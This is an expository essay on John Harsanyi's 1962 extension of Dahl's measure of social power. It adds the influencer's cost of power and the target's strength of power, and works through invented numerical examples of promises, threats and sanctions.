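# Harsanyi on the Cost and Strength of Power

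## Measuring power by its effects, and what Harsanyi found missing

Political scientists and sociologists most often use "social power" to mean the ability of one person or group to change what another does. In the 1950s several researchers proposed measuring it by the size of that change. The game theorist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, replied that a full measurement must also include what the influence costs the person who exerts it (the cost of power) and what refusal would cost the other person (the strength of power).

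In an invented example, two property developers in similar towns each want a councillor to vote for a building permit. If the developers do nothing, the chance of a yes vote is 0.2 in each town. The first developer phones her councillor, and the chance rises to 0.7. The second gets the same rise, but only by spending 5 million dollars on a park in the councillor's district. Judged only by their effect on the vote, the two developers have equal power, but many people will feel that this judgment misses something.

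### Dahl's measure of the amount of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known effects measure in *The Concept of Power* in 1957. He described a man on a street corner who commands passing drivers to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but nobody would say the man has power over them. A policeman who turns traffic left or right at a junction where it normally goes straight ahead does have power over the drivers. Dahl therefore defined power by saying that A, the influencer, has power over B, the target, to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A and B may be individuals, groups, offices or governments.

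Dahl thought that "the President has power over Congress" was true but nearly useless, and he asked for several more details. The base of power is the resources A can draw on, such as a president's patronage or constitutional veto. The means are the ways A uses the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the range of B's acts that A can affect, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The domain is the set of people over whom A has power. This definition of domain follows later usage, as in the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*; Dahl himself used "domain" as another word for the base and called the people affected "respondents".

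Scope and domain matter because power over one thing is often a poor guide to power over another. The political scientist David Baldwin points out in *Power and International Relations* that estimating Guatemala's potential power requires first knowing whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States.

The amount of power is the item that Dahl turned into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain act if A takes some step to bring it about, and p₂ the probability that B does the same act if A does not take that step. Then

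M = p₁ − p₂

where M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Dahl's main example is a student named Jones, who might or might not read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. Left alone, Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading it. Dahl imagines asking him politely, and the chance stays at 0.01, so a polite request gives Dahl no power over Jones's holiday reading. Then he threatens to fail Jones in his course. The chance jumps to 0.99, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base of this power is the teacher's right to fail a student, and the means is the threat. In a second example, a televised appeal by the President lifts the chance that the Senate will vote to increase taxes from 0.1 to 0.4, which makes M 0.3. Dahl made up both sets of figures to show how the measure works.

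M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does what A prompts and would never have done it otherwise. M is 0 when A has no power over B, and negative when A's attempt backfires. Dahl describes a father whose request that his son stay home and mow the lawn always sends the boy swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed. Dahl called this negative power and conceded that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. He also required that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between the two parties. The order matters when, for example, a company president secures instant obedience to every new policy he announces, but each policy came to him from the head of the sales department.

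### Ranking two influencers

To compare the power of two influencers, Dahl listed five ways they can differ: the base, the means, the scope, the number of people affected, and M. He thought only the last three compare power, because they concern what the targets do. Researchers study bases and means hoping to infer something about those responses. If they could observe the responses directly, they would have little reason to study bases and means when comparing power.

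Even the three that count do not combine into a single scale. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought that any answer to which had more power would be arbitrary unless someone was prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable. But he saw no difficulty when the acts and the people are the same, because the influencer with the larger M is then the more powerful. If the chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will back federal aid to education is 0.6 whatever Dahl does, and rises to 0.8 when their majority leader supports it, the majority leader has more power over them on that question than Dahl has.

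The two developers closely fit this easy case, since each wants the same vote from one councillor. M is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both, so they have equal power under Dahl's rule. The 5 million dollars is part of the means, which do not enter the subtraction.

Dahl left some room for a researcher who is uneasy about the tie. He allowed that someone who already knows the responses may then compare the efficiency of different means. He also made comparable means a condition for ranking two influencers by M, and he let each researcher decide what counts as comparable. A researcher could therefore decline to rank a telephone call against a park. But that would leave open which developer is more powerful, and the measure would still leave out the price of the park.

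### The debate Harsanyi entered

Harsanyi set out to answer Dahl, Herbert Simon and James March. According to *Interpersonal Power*, Simon studied the effects of power rather than its causes, and noticed how closely "A has power over B" resembles "A causes B's behaviour".

The political scientist William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, restated March's measure in ordinary words: the more a person can narrow the range of possible outcomes by his or her own choice, the more influence that person has. Suppose a committee could divide its budget in ten ways. If the chair's support for a plan leaves only two of the ten possible, while an ordinary member's support for the same plan leaves six, the chair has more influence. Riker showed that March's definition and Dahl's are quite different, and that neither follows from the other. Both definitions, like Simon's, identify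 power by the difference A makes.

Harsanyi came to the subject from the theory of bargaining. According to the Nobel Foundation's page *John C. Harsanyi*, he was born in Budapest in 1920, studied pharmacology there, and fled to Australia with his wife in 1950. From 1951 he worked in factory and clerical jobs by day and studied economics at the University of Sydney in the evenings. *Harsanyi, John Charles*, a biographical encyclopedia entry, traces his path from there to Stanford, where he wrote a doctoral dissertation on bargaining under the economist Kenneth Arrow. He later worked at Berkeley and received a third of the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on non-cooperative games, not his papers on power.

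Those papers appeared in 1962 in *Behavioral Science*, which had published Dahl's article five years earlier. In the first, Harsanyi agreed that a measure of power should include its effects, but he argued that it must also include the opportunity costs of both parties. A's are the costs of acquiring or using power over B, and B's are the costs of not complying, which measure the strength of B's incentive to comply. He used game theory to develop a separate measure for cases in which each party can put pressure on the other. In the second paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), he tried to extend the concepts of amount and strength of power to larger groups.

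### Utility, opportunity cost and the probability of compliance

Harsanyi's additions rest on ideas that are familiar to economists but may not be to other readers. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person, based on that person's own preferences. Two people who lose the same amount of money can lose very different amounts of utility. A 200-dollar fine may force a student to give up a trip home, while a surgeon may not notice any difference.

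When an outcome is uncertain, economists calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If refusing a demand brings a loss of 10 units with probability 0.3, and no loss otherwise, the expected loss is 3 units. *Interpersonal Power* places Harsanyi's 1962 theory among the expected-utility theories of power.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative a person gives up by choosing something else. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of a moviegoer who would otherwise have stayed at home with a book. The opportunity cost of the film is the money spent plus the pleasure of the book. An opportunity cost can also arise without any payment, as when Jones reads *The Great Transformation* and gives up whatever else he would have done with those days of his holiday. The developer who telephones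 gives up a few minutes of other work, while the one who builds the park gives up the best other use of 5 million dollars, perhaps a second building.

The same idea changes how we think about a target's willingness. In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), Baldwin asked whether college professors would like to work eight hours a day on an assembly line. He knew very few who would agree at three dollars an hour and very few who would refuse at a million. The question has no sensible answer until someone names the wage. Baldwin therefore thought it unhelpful to describe power as getting B to act against B's will. Citing Harsanyi, he saw the process as mainly one of A manipulating the opportunity costs that B attaches to each course of action. Dahl's threat fits this description well, because it makes not reading the book much worse without making the book any shorter.

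The probability of compliance, p₁ in Dahl's formula, is the chance that B does what A wants if A tries to bring it about. It is a probability because A seldom knows B's preferences and circumstances well enough to be certain. It is easiest to picture as a frequency, so that 0.4 means about four in ten similar appeals would succeed. The amount of power also depends on p₂, the chance that B would do the same thing without A's attempt. A government with a 90 per cent chance of getting its way in trade talks has shown no power if the chance would have been the same without its efforts.

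Estimating these probabilities from real events is hard. Dahl, with March and a third colleague, tried to do it for 34 United States senators. They calculated how often the Senate passed foreign-policy and tax measures between 1946 and 1954 when particular senators voted for or against them. The records included each senator's votes but not what he had done beforehand. A senator who guessed the majority's view and voted with it would have ranked near the top, even though he had influenced nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

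In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin imagines a customer, A, who wants a shopkeeper, B, to sell him a loaf of bread. A can pull out a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars, or pay the price on the tag. Each method has some chance of success and some cost. Suppose that the gun, the million and the ordinary price would each make the sale practically certain, and that B would hand over no bread if A did nothing. Then the amount of power, M, is close to 1 for all three, but the costs differ. With the gun, A risks prison and B may die if he refuses. With the million, A gives up a fortune and B would forgo one by refusing. At the ordinary price, A spends little and B would lose only the profit on one loaf by refusing.

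### How much the addition changed

Later writers have disagreed about the importance of Harsanyi's step. Rausser and Swinnen (2011), in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, overstate it when they credit him with bringing mathematical rigour, through game theory, to a subject that only sociologists had studied until then. Dahl and March were political scientists, and both had already published formal measures. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had produced a measure of voting power in 1954, based on Shapley's work on the value of games. Jack Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, more modestly described Harsanyi's work as an extension of Dahl's concept. He also proposed a modification of his own and warned of pitfalls in how Harsanyi had formulated the costs of power.

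Riker wrote in a footnote that Harsanyi had modified Dahl's and Shapley's definitions by adding opportunity costs, but that the changes "do not affect the basic theory", so he left them out of his discussion. That was reasonable for Riker's purpose, which was to sort definitions by the size of the group they apply to and by whether the power is over people or over outcomes. Adding costs changes neither classification. But this is a poor reason for leaving costs out of a comparison between the two developers, because they have equal amounts of power and the cost of the park is the most obvious remaining difference.

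## The strength of power: what refusal costs the target

Besides the price of the park, the two developers differ in how much a councillor would lose by refusing them. The councillor who got a telephone call would lose little by voting no, perhaps some goodwill. If the other developer will build the park only in return for a yes vote, the other councillor's district would lose the park if the councillor voted no. Harsanyi called the cost of refusing the strength of power, and it is much higher for the park than for the telephone call.

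Since the cost of refusing is an opportunity cost, a reward that B passes up counts as much as an equal penalty that B suffers. A tenant who refuses to move out early is 500 dollars worse off for refusing, whether the landlord offers 500 dollars for leaving or charges 500 dollars for staying. The tenant would much prefer the offer, but the incentive to leave is the same.

### How an influencer can change the cost of refusing

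A's obvious methods are promises and threats, which depend on what B does, but A can also give B something or take something away unconditionally. Baldwin, in *Inter-nation influence revisited*, reads Harsanyi as allowing for both kinds of method, together or separately. He imagines a country that wants its rival to build fewer warplanes. It could threaten to attack if the rival builds more than a certain number, or promise economic aid if it builds fewer. It could also buy up the raw materials that warplanes need, or give the rival materials that are useful for making cars but not planes. After the gift, the rival forgoes more cars than before for each factory that it keeps using to make planes. All four methods raise the opportunity cost of building warplanes, but only the threat and the promise involve a demand.

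Harsanyi's example of an unconditional method, which Baldwin quotes, is one country supplying arms to a second "without any strings attached" and so inducing it to attack a third. Baldwin adds in *Power and Social Exchange* that Harsanyi gave these cases extra attention because other writers often overlooked them.

### A model of compliance

A small model illustrates Harsanyi's idea of strength more exactly, though the model is not his own. As in Samuel and Zelditch (1986), *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, A promises B a reward r for doing something and threatens a penalty t for not doing it.

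Suppose a restaurant owner, A, wants a cook, B, to work on a Sunday. The owner promises a bonus worth r to the cook if he works, and threatens him with worse shifts, a loss worth t, if he refuses. Working also costs the cook x, the value of his lost Sunday. All three amounts are in the cook's own utility. If he works, he ends up with r − x. If he refuses, he ends up with −t. He therefore works when

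r − x > −t

Adding x and t to both sides gives

r + t > x

The left-hand side is the strength of the owner's power, S = r + t, and the cook complies when S is greater than x. If the cook values the bonus at 2 and avoiding the worse shifts at 4, then S is 6. With S at 6 both times, he works on an ordinary Sunday, when x is 3, but on the Sunday of his daughter's wedding, when x is 9, he refuses and takes the worse shifts.

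The cook's net loss from refusing is S − x, which is 3 on the ordinary Sunday and −3 on the day of the wedding. Keeping S and x apart is useful because S describes the pressure and x describes how much A is asking for.

The owner may not know the cook's plans, and so may not know x. Let F(S) be the probability that x is less than S, which is also the probability that the cook works. If he would never work on a Sunday unprompted, p₂ in Dahl's formula is 0 and the amount of power is F(S). For example, suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Then F(S) is S/10 for any strength up to 10, and a strength of 6 gives an amount of 0.6. Doubling the bonus from 2 to 4 raises the strength to 8 and the amount to 0.8. Once S reaches 10, the cook always works, so a larger bonus increases the strength but not the amount.

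Some targets would do the act anyway because they would enjoy it. For them x is negative, and the amount of power becomes F(S) − F(0). This formula applies to the two councillors. Suppose the cost of a yes vote to the councillor who is offered the park lies anywhere from −2 to 8, with equal probability. Left alone, he votes yes with probability 0.2. If the park is worth 5 to him, the probability rises to 0.7. The other councillor hardly cares about the permit, and her cost lies anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, again with equal probability. Left alone, she also votes yes with probability 0.2, and a telephone call that puts 0.5 units of goodwill at stake raises this to 0.7. The amount of power is 0.5 in both towns, although the park is a much stronger incentive than the call.

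That last comparison assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for both councillors. Baldwin raised this difficulty with the sociologist George Homans's definition of power, which requires comparing A's net reward with B's. The problem doesn't arise when the target is the same person each time, so strength is better suited to comparing two influencers who want something from one councillor than to comparing influencers in different towns.

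### When strength and amount come apart

The owner could make several other requests of the same cook. The figures below are invented, and in each row x is equally likely to take any value in the range.

| Request | Cost of compliance (x) | Strength (S) | Amount of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a Sunday | 0 to 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Move to a branch in another city | 10 to 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay ten minutes late | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

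The owner presses the cook hardest to move, but the cook refuses. A very weak incentive is always enough to get the extra ten minutes from him. Someone who saw only the cook's responses might conclude that the owner had put no pressure on him to move.

Baldwin thought that students of international politics made this mistake about economic sanctions. When he wrote in 1971, Rhodesia's white-minority government was still in power despite sanctions. He argued that sanctions might not change its behaviour but could still make its policies more expensive. Similarly, North Vietnam might be unable to make the Americans withdraw, but it could certainly raise their cost of staying. In both cases the amount of power could be zero while its strength was considerable.

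A refusal does not even show that the amount of power was zero. When the owner's power over the cook's Sundays is 0.6, the cook still refuses four times in ten. Baldwin gives the example of a powerful but unlucky country that raises the probability of what it wants from 0.1 to 0.9 and fails to get it. A country that raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and succeeds will look more powerful, although it raised the probability much less.

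Nuclear deterrence can have great strength but a small amount of power, even in cases that people usually count as successes. A country that refuses to be deterred could lose its cities, so the strength is enormous. But if the country would have held back with probability 0.99 anyway, the threat can raise that probability by at most 0.01. Baldwin pointed out that deterrence is usually aimed at acts that were already unlikely, whereas governments usually impose economic sanctions to compel a change. It is therefore unfair to compare the two methods by how often the target does what the influencer wants.

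On Dahl's definition, strength that changes nobody's behaviour should not count as power. Nagel noted that others, including the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, had defined power without requiring any effect on behaviour, and he used Harsanyi's concepts to work out how Cartwright's definition and Dahl's are related. Samuel and Zelditch describe Cartwright's as a field theory, in which power is the capacity to affect the psychological forces acting on a person. The cook who refuses to move has still felt such a force. It seems better to report both numbers than to argue over which to call "power".

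### Acting against one's will

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Many writers have taken this to mean that power makes people act against their will, whereas exchange is voluntary. The cook who works on an ordinary Sunday is hard to classify as either, because he would rather have stayed at home but, given the bonus and the threat, prefers to work.

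B's willingness depends on the incentives, as in Baldwin's example of the professors and the assembly line. Baldwin accepted that willingness matters for measuring power, and objected only to treating it as a yes-or-no question, as the phrase "against B's will" does. He cited the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Neil Smelser, who thought that the logic of supply and demand schedules applies to rewards and penalties in all social life. F is a schedule of this kind, because it gives the probability that B complies at each level of incentive.

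The sociologist Peter Blau wanted to keep power separate from exchange. He conceded that a customer who pays for a diamond ring "technically" imposes his will on the jeweller, but said we should not confuse him with a gangster who takes the ring at gunpoint. Baldwin replied that a broad concept of power need not confuse them, because it can still distinguish rewards from punishments. He also thought this distinction is less fixed than it looks. "Your money or your life" sounds like a threat when an outlaw says it, but it may sound more like an offer when a doctor says it to a patient who will die within a year without an expensive operation. Hostages sometimes thank hijackers for letting them live, and Baldwin suggested that they do so when they have had time to get used to the prospect of dying.

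The choice of starting point does not affect S, the strength of power. If a robber's victim takes being alive as the starting point, the robber threatens a penalty t equal to the value of the victim's life. If the victim already expects to die, being spared is a reward r of the same size. The sum r + t is the same in both descriptions, and so is the victim's incentive to hand over the money.

Baldwin's argument is convincing about why B complies, but less helpful for judging how A has treated B. Suppose working the Sunday lowers the cook's utility by 3. A bonus worth 6 with no threat leaves him 3 better off than if the owner had never asked, while a threat worth 6 with no bonus leaves him 3 worse off. He works and S is 6 in both cases, but most people would call only the threat coercive. A description of the owner's power should therefore give r and t separately as well as their sum.

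### Power as the target's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962) reached a similar idea through different reasoning in *Power-Dependence Relations*, published the same year as Harsanyi's papers. He complained that researchers treated power as a property of a person rather than of a relationship. He proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants something A can provide and falls as that thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. A child with many possible playmates depends less on any one of them. Emerson remarked in a footnote that the economists' notion of opportunity cost is similar, since an employee with other job offers depends less on the current employer.

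Suppose a job is worth 10 to a worker, and the next-best job is worth 7 after counting the trouble of moving. She would lose 3 if she were dismissed. If a new factory opens nearby and offers work worth 9, she would lose only 1. Her employer has the same money and the same right to dismiss her, but the threat of dismissal is only a third as strong. Subtracting one value from the other is just the simplest way to combine them. Emerson stated the direction of each value's effect and left the exact formula to empirical research.

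Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he equated this resistance with the cost to B of meeting A's demand. In the model, that cost is x, and the largest x that A can overcome is S. So what Emerson calls power is close to what Harsanyi calls the strength of power, and quite different from what Dahl calls its amount.

Emerson also distinguished two ways the weaker party may respond to a painful demand. In his example, a young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to go out with a man who also sees other women and begins to make sexual advances. She may revise her moral views so that giving in hurts less, which he called cost reduction. Or she may lose interest in dating and turn to a career, which he called a balancing operation. Only the second response makes her less dependent on the man.

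Cost reduction can raise the measured amount of power without changing its strength. If the cook gets used to working on Sundays, and his cost now lies between 0 and 8 instead of between 0 and 10, a strength of 6 gives an amount of 0.75 instead of 0.6, even though the owner has offered and threatened nothing more. Emerson suggested that the same process may occur when members of low castes come to give up their freedom without feeling the loss.

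Samuel and Zelditch object that Emerson's theory describes the structure of a relationship but not what people do within it. An employer whose workers have nowhere else to work may never threaten to dismiss anyone. Dependence therefore measures the cost A could impose on B's refusal by withholding what B wants. The actual cost on a particular occasion depends on what A does, or on what B expects A to do.

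### Persuasion and concealed manipulation

Much influence involves no reward or penalty. In one of Baldwin's examples, A controls the temperature of B's room and turns up the heat until B takes off a sweater. B never learns that anyone was trying to influence him. Dahl's broad concept would count this as power, but the reward r and the penalty t are both zero. If strength is only r + t, A's power has zero strength even though it changed B's behaviour.

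Harsanyi's definition also covers the sweater example. The heat makes the sweater more unpleasant to wear, so B's opportunity cost of keeping it on has risen, even though A has asked for nothing that B could refuse. Let d be the amount by which such an unconditional step makes the act more attractive relative to the alternative. B then acts when r + t + d is greater than x, and this sum is the strength of A's power. If x is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, a d of 3 gives A an amount of power of 0.3 without any promise or threat. The country that supplies arms unconditionally also exerts power through d, because the weapons make an attack less costly.

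Information can also raise the expected cost of refusal. Suppose a driver, B, thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the bridge ahead is closed. Getting stuck there would cost him 10 and a detour would cost him 5. His expected cost of driving on is 1, so he drives on. A then tells him that the bridge is closed, and he raises the chance to 0.9. Driving on now has an expected cost of 9, so he takes the detour. The warning raised the expected cost of ignoring it by 8, although A has no control over the bridge. If A was lying, B still takes the detour, even though driving on would have cost him nothing extra. To explain his choice, strength has to mean the cost B expects, not the cost he would actually suffer. Baldwin accordingly wrote that A changes B's perceptions of opportunity costs.

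In 1968 Nagel proposed modifying Harsanyi's concept to allow directly for the manipulation of information and for anticipated reactions. In an anticipated reaction, B changes course because of what B expects A to do, without waiting for a demand. For instance, a newspaper editor might drop a story about a large advertiser who has never complained. If she sees a 0.3 chance of losing business worth 20 to her, her expected loss from printing the story is 6, as strong an incentive as the restaurant owner's bonus and threat together. Nagel argued that Dahl's conditions exclude such cases because they require a positive action by A and a demonstrable connection between A and B. The advertiser has done nothing, so a researcher has no action whose effect can be measured.

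Samuel and Zelditch explain that Nagel dealt with this by making subjective expected utility central to his theory. The probabilities are B's own beliefs, so compliance depends on what B expects of A, not on what A actually does. They class Harsanyi's theory as deterministic, meaning that B picks the option with the greatest utility without weighing probabilities. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* instead puts Harsanyi among the expected-utility theorists. Nagel therefore added something substantial on Samuel and Zelditch's reading, while on the encyclopedia's he mostly applied an existing method to cases that Harsanyi had not treated directly.

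Samuel and Zelditch suspect that even Nagel's approach understates how much power comes from expectations. B may form these expectations from A's past behaviour, a third party's report, experience of similar people or upbringing. They suggest that, over time, the same resources produce more compliance while A makes fewer demands and threats. They admit that these are intuitions drawn from their own observations. If they are right, counting only the promises and threats A makes will underestimate the strength of A's power most in the relationships where that power is best established.

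They also read Harsanyi as limiting power to compliance that comes from a desire for rewards or a fear of penalties, which excludes persuasion and accepted authority. That limit would answer the objection by narrowing what counts as power, but it fits badly with the arms example. The country that attacks its neighbour already has the weapons and is not attacking to earn them.

The model can include authority. An anonymous referee quoted by Baldwin observed that people readily accept orders from a government they regard as legitimate, whereas a weak country that gives in too readily to a stronger one may lose prestige at home and abroad. In the model, legitimacy lowers x and the humiliation of giving in raises it. Two influencers who offer the same reward and threaten the same penalty can therefore get different results from the same target.

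Persuasion that changes what B values is harder to fit in. Suppose a friend convinces B that eating meat is wrong, and B gives it up. We learn more if we treat this as a fall in x, since giving up meat has become easier for B, and say that the friend had a large amount of power with a strength of zero. We could instead count the bad conscience B would now have from eating meat as the strength of the friend's power. But then any change of mind that led B to act would count as a cost of not acting, and strength would add nothing to what we already knew from the change in behaviour.

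## The cost of power: what influence costs the influencer

Harsanyi's cost of power is what a person gives up to acquire power over someone and to use it. Suppose a friend persuades B to stop eating meat. B's diet changes equally whether this takes one conversation or a year of them, but the cost to the friend is higher in the second case because it takes much more time.

### Acquiring power and using it

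Before a government can threaten to invade its neighbour, it needs an army. Recruiting and equipping the soldiers is a cost of acquiring power, and sending them across the border is a cost of using it. People easily confuse the two because they call the army itself "power". Baldwin, in *Money and Power*, treats an army as a resource, or what Dahl called a base of power. Money is also a resource. A chest of gold would have given Robinson Crusoe no purchasing power until Friday arrived, because he had no one to buy from.

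Resources differ in how much of their cost comes from acquiring them and how much from using them. Baldwin notes that a reputation for honesty can sometimes serve a buyer almost as well as money. The reputation may take years to build, but the buyer still has it after using it to get goods on credit, whereas a banknote takes less time to earn and is gone once spent.

A may also have a resource for reasons unrelated to B. Dahl's right to fail Jones came with his teaching post. He presumably did not become a professor to gain power over Jones, so the years he spent qualifying are not a cost of that power. Carrying out his threat to fail Jones for not reading *The Great Transformation* would still cost him something, such as the trouble of defending the grade to a dean.

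Governments sometimes acquire power before they need it. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measured how unequally pairs of countries depended on imports from each other over about 20 years. They found that when relations worsen and a country expects disputes, it adjusts its trade to build power over the other. If that means buying from a more expensive supplier, the higher price is a cost of acquiring power, and the country pays it even if the dispute never comes.

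Once A has the resource, the cost of using it depends on what else A could do with it now, not on its original price. Baldwin criticised a model by the political scientist David Singer in which A keeps applying its available resources to B until A predicts that no attempt would succeed. The model would be right if the resources were otherwise idle. A mayor whose six aides have nothing to do may as well send all six to lobby a councillor. But if the aides are busy with a housing plan, the mayor should stop when sending another aide would hurt the plan more than it would help the lobbying.

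### Money spent and alternatives forgone

A president who promises a judgeship to win one senator's vote spends no money, but can no longer offer that judgeship to another senator. The cost of the promise is whatever the president could otherwise have got for the judgeship, perhaps a vote on a treaty.

Spending can also overstate the cost. Suppose the developer who builds the park for 5 million dollars could have put the money into a second building worth 6 million to her, but the park raises the value of her houses by 2 million. Building the park then leaves her 4 million worse off, which is its opportunity cost.

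Finding out what B wants also has a cost. Baldwin points out that a going market price saves both the buyer and the seller the cost of learning what the other will accept. A customer buying a loaf of bread only has to read the price tag. A councillor's vote has no such price, so a developer may spend weeks learning whether the councillor would rather have a park or a bus route.

### Promises cost more when they succeed, threats when they fail

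The restaurant owner pays the bonus only if the cook works on Sunday, and gives him worse shifts only if he refuses. If the owner succeeds, the cost is the bonus; if the owner fails, it is whatever trouble the worse shifts cause. Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), took this asymmetry from the economist Thomas Schelling and worked out several of its consequences.

In the invented example of the cook, x is again anywhere from 0 to 10, and an incentive of 6 succeeds with probability 0.6. Suppose first that the owner promises a bonus that the cook values at 6 and that costs the owner 6 to pay. The owner pays only when the incentive succeeds, so the average cost is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

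Suppose the owner instead threatens a penalty of 6, and imposing it would cost the owner 3, perhaps because the kitchen would then run badly. This threat also succeeds with probability 0.6. The owner has to impose the penalty only when the threat fails, so the average cost is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

The following averages assume that the cost to the owner still equals the full size of a promise and half the size of a threat.

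| Size of promise or threat | Probability of success | Average cost of promise | Average cost of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Raising the promise from 6 to 9 more than doubles its average cost, because the owner pays a larger bonus and pays it more often. Raising the threat from 6 to 9 lowers its average cost from 1.2 to 0.45. Imposing the penalty would now cost the owner 4.5, but the cook refuses only one time in ten.

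Baldwin similarly reasoned that big threats cost A little on average, because a bigger threat is more likely to succeed and so A is less likely to have to carry it out. The table shows that this holds only for threats that are already fairly large. Raising the threat from 2 to 5 increases the average cost from 0.8 to 1.25, because the cook still refuses half the time and each refusal costs the owner much more.

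The asymmetry also affects what A should do when unsure of the chance of success. A threat of 12 would cost the owner no more than a threat of 10, since the cook would comply with either, but a bonus of 12 would cost 2 more than a bonus of 10 and achieve no more. So, as Baldwin observed, a cautious influencer will tend to make larger threats and smaller promises.

When success is unlikely enough, a promise costs less than a threat. A museum that offers a huge reward for a painting stolen fifty years ago, for example, will probably never have to pay it. In the table, the promise of 2 costs less than the threat of 2, and with these figures a promise costs less whenever the probability of success is below one third.

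Governments are in the opposite position when they enforce the law, because most people obey. Suppose 95 people in 100 obey a law. Rewarding each of them with 1 unit would cost 95 units, while punishing the other five at 3 units each would cost 15. The political scientist Karl Deutsch used this kind of comparison to argue that punishments usually cost less than rewards. Baldwin replied that the comparison has little relevance to relations between countries, where an influencer is less likely to get its way. He expected rewards to be more useful there than people generally believed.

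Baldwin did not test this hypothesis. It was one of fourteen about rewards and punishments that he had reached by deduction, by intuitive observation, or by borrowing findings from outside politics. The arithmetic behind the asymmetry is sound, but whether governments choose between promises and threats on that basis is an empirical question.

### When B doubts A, or A does not follow through

The table assumes that the cook believes the owner and that the owner always follows through. Suppose instead that the cook sees only a 0.5 chance that the owner will carry out the threat of 6. The cook's expected loss from refusing is then 3, so the threat succeeds with probability 0.3, half as often as before. If the owner punishes every refusal, the owner's average cost is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, nearly twice what it was.

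A promised reward costs less on average when the person it is offered to doubts he will get it, because he is less likely to comply. If the cook sees only a 0.5 chance of getting the bonus of 6, he works with probability 0.3. The owner pays the bonus only when the cook works, so the average cost falls from 3.6 to 1.8.

Larger threats may also be harder to believe. Baldwin assumed in a footnote that the size of a threat or promise does not affect its credibility, but admitted this was questionable in other contexts. Suppose the cook fully believes a threat of 6 but sees only a one-in-three chance that the owner would carry out a threat of 9. The larger threat then has a strength of only 3, and the cook refuses seven times in ten. The average cost of the larger threat is 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15, compared with 1.2 for the smaller one.

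The cook has good reason to doubt the threat. Once he has refused, the owner has already lost his work that Sunday, and punishing him would cost the owner a further 3. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that a threat's credibility may depend on what carrying it out would cost the party making it. A can make a threat more credible by making it costly to back down. A government can place troops as a "trip wire" across an enemy's path, or declare that its national honour is at stake. The restaurant owner could announce the threat in front of all the staff. If backing down would then cost the owner 4 in lost authority, the owner would lose less by carrying out the threat at a cost of 3.

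Having a milder response available lowers the cost of a failed threat, but it can also make the threat less credible, which may make failure more likely. Schelling noted that readiness to fight a limited war may weaken a threat of massive retaliation, because it gives the threatener a less harmful option.

An owner who never follows through pays nothing in bonuses or penalties. If the cook believes in a penalty of 9, he refuses one time in ten, and only then does he discover that the threat was a bluff. If he believes in a bonus of 9, he works nine times in ten, and he discovers the broken promise when he does. A bluff is therefore much easier to keep up than a false promise.

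Baldwin discusses a supervisor who promises an employee a favour and never delivers it. At first, the employee's compliance costs the supervisor nothing. But Baldwin adds that parents know how much harder it is to break this week's promise of a trip to the cinema after breaking last week's. If the supervisor has to promise more next time to persuade anyone, the increase is a delayed cost of the first promise.

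### Costs that a successful threat still leaves

A threat that works may still be costly, partly because A has to check whether B obeys. A restaurant owner who threatens to dismiss cooks for not washing their hands must watch them, since the threat gives them no reason to wash when they can avoid being seen. Baldwin expected A to spend more on surveillance when using punishments than when using rewards. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had argued that A need not monitor B at all when using rewards, because B will come forward with proof. Baldwin thought this went too far, since B might fail to provide the proof or might fake it.

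Threats can also damage the rest of the relationship. Baldwin distinguished a "spill-over effect" on other current issues from a "scar effect" on the future. American punishments aimed at communism made it harder to cooperate with communist countries on trade and air pollution. Past American interventions in Latin America still affected relations there when he wrote. Rewards may have the opposite effects and make B more willing to cooperate.

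Suppose each threat costs the owner 2 units in checking and resentment, whether or not it works. The average cost of the threat of 6 then rises from 1.2 to 3.2, not far below the 3.6 for the promise. A little goodwill from the bonus would make the promise less costly than the threat.

Threats may require resources that are expensive to acquire. For example, a navy might cost 100 units and be useful only for making threats, which cost an average of 1.2 units each. Equally effective promises would cost 3.6 units each and require no navy. Each threat would therefore save 2.4 units, so the navy would recover its cost only after 42 disputes.

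Sometimes A starts punishing B first and offers to stop when B complies. Schelling's example of such a "compellent" threat was tipping a boat until the other person agrees to row. Baldwin preferred to describe this as a punishment followed by a promise to end it. His description makes the costs easier to see, because A bears the cost of the punishment from the start. An embargo that costs A one unit a month and succeeds after ten months costs A ten units, whereas threatening the same embargo would have cost nothing if B had given in at once.

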